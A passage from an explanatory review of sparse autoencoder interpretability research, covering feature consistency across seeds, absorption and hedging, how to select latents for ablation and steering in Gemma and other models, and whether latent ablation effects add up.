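| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

When Li shuffled the pairs, none passed, so the agreement is not accidental. But pairs with similar directions did not always pass. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that matched well in both the directions they read and the directions they write failed.

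If the second SAE had merely split the first one's latent, a combination of its latents should reproduce the ablation. Li tried adding up to eight latents and also fitted a weighted sum of all of them. In the DINOv2 setting with 3,072 latents, 1,795 pairs passed with the first method and 1,852 with the second, barely more than the 1,790 that passed with single counterparts. Where the original match was weak, the weighted sum almost never passed. Simple splitting therefore doesn't explain most of the failures.

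Agreement between seeds is also weaker evidence than it seems. Hedging and absorption both lower the training loss, so every seed may learn the same distorted latent. A latent that reappears in each SAE could still mix two features or fail to activate on some examples of the feature it represents.

### One true feature, or no single unit

On one reading, the model has a definite feature and a better dictionary would find it. First letters fit this reading well, because the model has an S direction that the dictionary divides among several entries. A single linear probe recognised first letters better than the best latent in any of the Gemma Scope SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested, and the model spelled "short" using the part of latent 1085 that lay along the probe's direction.

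Better training can reduce this problem. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. If a general latent failed to fire on some words, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct those activations less accurately, because it has no word-specific latents to compensate. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that, in a toy model, this method recovered a general feature that an ordinary SAE absorbed.

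But the inner dictionaries are narrow, so they hedge more. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso reduced the weight of the inner dictionaries in the loss until the two errors roughly cancelled. In their toy model, this gave an almost perfect dictionary. In Gemma-2-2B, a moderate reduction improved several benchmark scores compared with both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. However, no single weight is likely to suit every feature.

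The other reading is that some concepts have no single unit to find. The days of the week lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions. Latents with non-negative activations can cover a circle in many ways, such as with three broad directions, seven narrow ones, or any rotation of either set. Training with different seeds could then produce different latents that span the same plane, and no single latent would be the feature. Li cites a study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which subspaces reappeared across seeds but single features did not, as expected under this reading.

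A concept that looks like a single unit may have parts. Chanin and colleagues describe earlier work in which a second SAE, trained on the directions of the first, split an "Einstein" latent into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Leask and colleagues, who found that independently trained SAEs decompose the same activations inconsistently and argue that SAEs do not find one correct set of basic parts ("canonical units").

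Zhang and colleagues calculate when an SAE should use one latent for a whole family, such as fruit, instead of one for each member. Suppose $k$ members are present, each with a distinctive part of squared length $\alpha^2$, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents cost $\lambda k$ and reconstruct everything. A shared latent costs only $\lambda$ but loses the distinctive parts, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is cheaper when

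$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, separate latents give the lower total for two members (1.6 against 1.8), and a shared latent gives the lower total for five (3.3 against 4.0). Which option is lower depends on $\lambda$, which the researcher sets, so a dictionary's units partly depend on its settings. But the calculation keeps the underlying features fixed, so it doesn't imply that the model has no definite units of its own.

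Zhang and colleagues also added these directions to the activations of Pythia-160M. The family direction and individual members' directions raised the score of the family's name by the same median amount. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect belongs to the whole subspace and not to one latent. However, in their model every member's direction includes the family direction, so adding a member's direction would have this effect even if the family had a single true feature.

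A researcher could separate the two readings by training SAEs of increasing quality with many seeds, widths and training recipes, then ablating the best match for a concept in each. If there is one true feature, the ablations should become more alike as the SAEs improve, and their effect should approach that of projecting out the best single direction. If the concept is a subspace, the matching latents should keep varying across SAEs while the subspace they span stays the same. Removing the whole subspace should then work consistently, while removing any one direction in it should remove only part of the concept.

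The researcher would also need to know how much the training method alone makes SAEs differ. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial data with 16,384 known features, many of them in hierarchies, represented in 768 dimensions. If SAEs differ as much on these data, which have true units by construction, as they do on a language model, then their differences on the language model are little evidence of whether it has such units.

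This comparison has to include ablations, because a feature can have the right direction and still have no causal effect. Bal's forum post *I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a toy network with known features, 77 per cent of the features an SAE had apparently recovered, judging by cosine similarity, had no causal effect.

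## Choosing the right features and removing them together

When ablating a latent changes nothing, as with most of the recovered features in Bal's toy network, the researcher may have removed the wrong one, and another feature may control the behaviour. This explanation is hard to refute because there is always another latent to try. But if it is right, better ways of choosing latents should produce larger effects, and removing a few well-chosen latents should be enough to change the behaviour.

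### Input latents and output latents

Researchers usually choose a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Arad and colleagues argue that this method often picks the wrong latents for steering. They distinguish input latents, which respond to particular tokens in the text, from output latents, which make the model produce particular tokens. To score a latent for both roles, they apply the logit lens to its direction and list the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most.

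The input score uses texts that strongly activate the latent. It is the share of the most strongly activating tokens that also appear in the list of 20. For the output score, the researchers give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplify the latent heavily. They then find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

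where $r$ is that token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is this value minus the value without the edit, which is close to zero on a neutral prompt. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so even a token ranked 2,560th loses only 1 per cent, and the score is practically the token's probability.

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from the word "primary". The "hair" latent, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

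Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. Input latents were common in the first half of the layers and output latents in the last third, while latents in the layers between scored low on both. The few latents that scored high on both tended to promote words that often accompany the concept. For example, amplifying a "contact" latent made the model write "lenses".

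Selecting latents by output score improved steering, but it accounts for only part of the roughly threefold gain over the original results. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, SAE steering of Gemma-2-9B originally scored 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues scored 0.546 and 0.470 after dropping latents with an output score below 0.1. Their own rerun without filtering scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter itself raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. Prompting the model scored 1.07 at both layers.

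The benchmark also pairs each concept with a latent in advance. The filter excludes low-scoring pairs instead of finding a better latent for the same concept, so part of the gain may come from dropping concepts that are hard to steer.

These experiments amplify latents, so they show which ones are sufficient to produce a word. The output score is a poor guide to which latents to remove. A latent with a high score may be inactive on the prompt being studied, and zero-ablating it there would do nothing. An input latent in an early layer may be necessary because later layers use it, even though its direction promotes no useful words.

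### What a probe reads and what changes the answer

Tiwari and colleagues tested selection on removal itself. To find the latents whose ablation changed some of Gemma-2-9B's True/False answers, they combined two rankings. The first starts from a probe, a direction $w$ that separates true statements from false ones, and ranks each latent by how closely its direction aligns with it, $|w \cdot d_i|$. The second ranks latents by how much a small change in their activation would change the model's answer:

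$$\text{average of } \left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}\right|, \qquad M = \mathrm{logit}(\text{True}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{False})$$

The rankings share only 12 of their top 100 latents, although chance would give fewer than one. The researchers then ablated different sets of 16 latents and measured how many answers flipped and how far the probe's output shifted relative to its usual size.

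| How the 16 latents were chosen | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment combined with activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe alone | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the latents most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but flipped half as many of the model's answers. A probe can therefore detect truth through latents that the model barely uses to answer.

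Both rankings used alone ignore how active a latent is. To a first approximation, setting latent $i$ to zero changes the answer by

$$\Delta M \approx -a_i\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

A latent with a gradient of 0.5 contributes nothing if its activation is 0, while one with a gradient of 0.1 and an activation of 6 contributes 0.6 logits. The best set in the table takes activation into account. To find it, Tiwari and colleagues learned a weight for each latent so that the actual contributions of a few latents would reproduce the probe's output. This method found the most effective latents without using any information about the model's answers. The probe therefore contained useful information about what drives behaviour, but alignment alone was a poor way to extract it.

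The best 16 latents flipped almost three times as many answers as the 16 most aligned with the probe, so selection matters a great deal. But projecting out the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, hardly more than the best 16 latents did. Over 80 per cent of answers stayed the same either way, and a better choice of latents along this direction is unlikely to change that. Intervening on another direction, layer or token position might flip more.

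Removing more latents can also undo the effect. Tiwari and colleagues ablated latents that were high in both rankings, adding them to the ablated set in order of importance. The share of flipped answers peaked at 31 per cent with 96 latents and fell to 10 per cent with all 126. The last 30 mostly pushed the answer the other way, so removing them cancelled much of the earlier change. Both rankings use absolute values, so they don't distinguish latents that support "True" from those that support "False". A researcher who tested only the full set of 126 would greatly underestimate the effect of the first 96.

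The results also varied by topic. Ablating the 16 latents high in both rankings flipped 24 per cent of answers about Spanish–English translation and none about animal classes. On statements that played no part in choosing the latents, ablating a set high in both rankings still flipped more answers than ablating an equal number of latents aligned only with the probe (12.2 per cent compared with 8.5 per cent), but the gap was smaller than in the main test.

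### Removing a set at once

Much larger effects come from tasks in which the model has to follow a pattern in the prompt, known as in-context learning. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, gave Gemma-2-2B four such tasks:

- **Copying:** The prompt contains a string of random words, then repeats part of it, and the model has to give the word that came next the first time.
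- **Word labels:** The prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of words, such as "find" for "produce" and "smell". The model has to spot one of these sets among unrelated words and give its label.
- **Invented rules:** The prompt states rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the model has to complete one for a new case.
- **Translation:** The prompt gives a few translated words, and the model has to translate another.

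They used three SAEs trained at layer 12, each with about 65,000 latents: an ordinary ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE (which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents), and a Matryoshka SAE. For each task, they selected latents that were active at the last token of the prompt in at least 90 per cent of examples and across nearly all versions of the task. They then set all the selected latents to zero at that token, leaving the SAE's reconstruction error in place.

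The table gives the number of latents removed and the accuracy afterwards. The figures in brackets are averages over 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their latents were active.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 latents: 95.7% (98.3%) | 5 latents: 65.1% (95.7%) | 4 latents: 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Word labels | 25 latents: 76.5% (93.4%) | 9 latents: 18.4% (93.6%) | 14 latents: 19.9% (94.7%) |
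| Invented rules | 78 latents: 71.3% (94.4%) | 22 latents: 47.1% (95.7%) | 20 latents: 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 27 latents: 89.9% (98.7%) | 14 latents: 72.9% (98.2%) | 16 latents: 66.0% (97.5%) |

The researchers kept only examples that the model answered correctly, so accuracy before the edit was 100 per cent. Removing nine of the 65,000 latents at one token lowered accuracy on word labels to 18.4 per cent, while removing matched random sets lowered it by only about 6 percentage points.

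As Hoang and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that any one of the nine latents is necessary. They report accuracy for the whole set but not for each latent alone, so the result could come from one crucial latent, several that each contribute a little, or latents that can replace one another.

They don't report the wrong answers either. If the model chose another label from the prompt, it was probably still doing the task but no longer selecting the right label. The wrong label would then be a runner-up, much like "habit" in the rhyme. If the model instead repeated one of the unrelated words, it had probably stopped applying the rule.

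The choice of dictionary made a large difference in the same model. On word labels, removing 25 ReLU latents did far less harm than removing 9 TopK latents. The ReLU dictionary may spread the same information over more latents, or the selection rule may have missed the important ones, so a small effect with one dictionary is weak evidence that the behaviour has no compact set of features.

Some latents served more than one task. In the TopK dictionary, four of the five copying latents were also among the nine word-label latents. None of the latents selected for these tasks were among those the researchers had selected, by a different method, for recalling a city's country.

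Refusal, the best case for a single controlling feature, also seems to have shared and specialised parts. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that different kinds of refusal share a common component, but some refusals unrelated to safety persist when the safety-related component is absent.

### The same latent, different replacements

Removing even a well-chosen latent may not produce a characteristic replacement behaviour. Hoang and colleagues also ablated each latent alone on up to 64 prompts and recorded how the logits of all tokens changed. They counted a latent's effect as consistent if these changes pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between prompts.

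The four tasks and three dictionaries gave 239 selections, counting a latent once for each task it was selected for. Only three had a consistent effect. We would expect inconsistent effects from a latent that helps to copy whatever word the prompt contains. Removing it lowers the score of "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another, so the words whose scores rise will differ too.

Of the 10,632 factual-knowledge latents that were selected for recalling a city's country and had enough data to analyse, only 25 had a fixed effect. Between 14 and 36 per cent, depending on the dictionary, had effects that varied within a few directions. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" latent might favour another country on one prompt and another language on a different prompt. If so, a replacement seen on a single prompt is weak evidence of what the latent does in general.

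### Do single effects add up?

A researcher who knows what each latent does alone would like to predict what removing several will do. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, developed a way to test this. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active latents at one layer and token. They keep some subset $S$ of these and remove the rest:

$$h(S) = h - \sum_{i \notin S} a_i d_i$$

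Everything else in the activation stays the same, including the SAE's error. They let the model continue from $h(S)$ and measure a response $g(S)$, such as the logit gap between a right and a wrong answer. After doing this for many random subsets, they fit an additive model, in which each latent that is kept adds a fixed amount:

$$\hat g(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

The additivity residual is the share of the variance in $g$ that the best additive model does not explain. It is zero if the effects add up exactly. A second model adds a term for each pair of latents, which counts only when both latents are kept.

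Adding up the effects of removing two latents separately can give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing both. Suppose that removing either latent lowers a model's score on some behaviour by 5 per cent, but removing both lowers it by 60 per cent. In a second case, removing either lowers the score by 40 per cent, but removing both lowers it by only 45 per cent.

| Case | Both kept | Only the first kept | Only the second kept | Neither kept | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
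|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 100 | 95 | 95 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| Overlap on one path | 100 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 80 | 45 |

In the first case, either latent can produce most of the effect on its own, so the loss is large only when both are removed. In the second, most of the effect depends on both latents, so removing either one causes most of the loss, and removing the other as well adds only 5. Testing the latents separately in this case would count the same loss twice.

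The pair's interaction is the sum of the single losses minus the joint loss:

$$g(\text{both}) - g(\text{first}) - g(\text{second}) + g(\text{neither})$$

The pair's interaction is −50 for redundancy and +35 for overlap. The additivity residual squares the interaction, which removes its sign, so these opposite arrangements get nearly the same value, 0.26 for redundancy and 0.23 for overlap. A researcher has to check the sign of the interaction to tell them apart.

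The additive model's estimates can also differ from ordinary ablation results. In the redundant case, it assigns each latent an effect of 30, the average of the effect of removing it when the other is present (5) and when the other is missing (55). Ablating one latent in the intact model would show an effect of only 5. A small additivity residual means that some set of fixed effects fits well, but single ablations may give different effects.

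### Near-additive logits and fragile behaviours

Ma and colleagues applied the test to Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six tasks, including subject–verb agreement, factual recall and the name-completion task. At one fairly late layer in each model, the additive model typically left between 1.5 and 8.2 per cent of the variance unexplained. Its predicted order of the subsets already matched the measured order closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding pairs improved the predicted order in all 18 combinations of model and task, and raised the average correlation to 0.996.

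These results leave room for redundancy, because most of the responses were logits or logit gaps, and a behaviour can be redundant even when effects on logits add up. In the invented model with two French latents, each latent added a fixed amount to the logit lead, and either one alone kept French ahead. The excess joint effect in French could arise in the same way, without any interaction between the latents inside the model.

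Accuracy can also make latents appear to overlap when they don't. If accuracy can't fall below chance, and removing either latent alone brings it close to chance, removing both can lower it only slightly further. Researchers should report logits alongside accuracy before they interpret a pattern like 5, 5 and 60 or 40, 40 and 45. Even in logits, an interaction can come from later components, such as counterweights, rather than from the latents.

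The additive model worked less well in earlier layers. For factual recall in Mistral, it left 27 per cent unexplained at layer 8 and 5.5 per cent at layer 24. The unexplained share fell with depth in eight of nine comparisons, all except name copying in Llama. One reason is that less computation remains after a late edit, so the effects have fewer chances to interact.

To check whether the SAE divides the activation arbitrarily, Ma and colleagues mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new vectors with the same total and the same span. The mixed vectors had a larger median residual than the original latents in all 18 cases, which counts against an arbitrary division. However, the size of the difference varied. In Mistral, the median residual for subject–verb agreement was 12.0 per cent with the mixed vectors and 2.2 per cent with the original latents, but for number comparisons it was 6.6 and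 6.5 per cent.

The effects of adding directions across many layers were much less predictable. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The additive model left 64 per cent of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and the pairwise model left 39 per cent. Early edits change the activations that later ones act on, which could explain part of the difference. Measuring accuracy instead of logits could explain some of the rest.

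The method can also miss redundancy among many latents. If any one of nine latents is enough to sustain a behaviour, the behaviour fails only when all nine are removed. When each latent is kept or removed at random, this happens in about one subset in 512. Ma and colleagues used 384 subsets per prompt in their main experiments, so on average they would see such a failure less than once per prompt.

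For the nine word-label latents, however, a researcher could test every subset, since there are only 512. If one latent is crucial, accuracy should fall whenever it is removed, but if the latents can replace one another, accuracy should stay high until few or none remain. Recording the wrong answers for each subset would also show whether the model switches to another label once the first latents are removed or only once all nine are.
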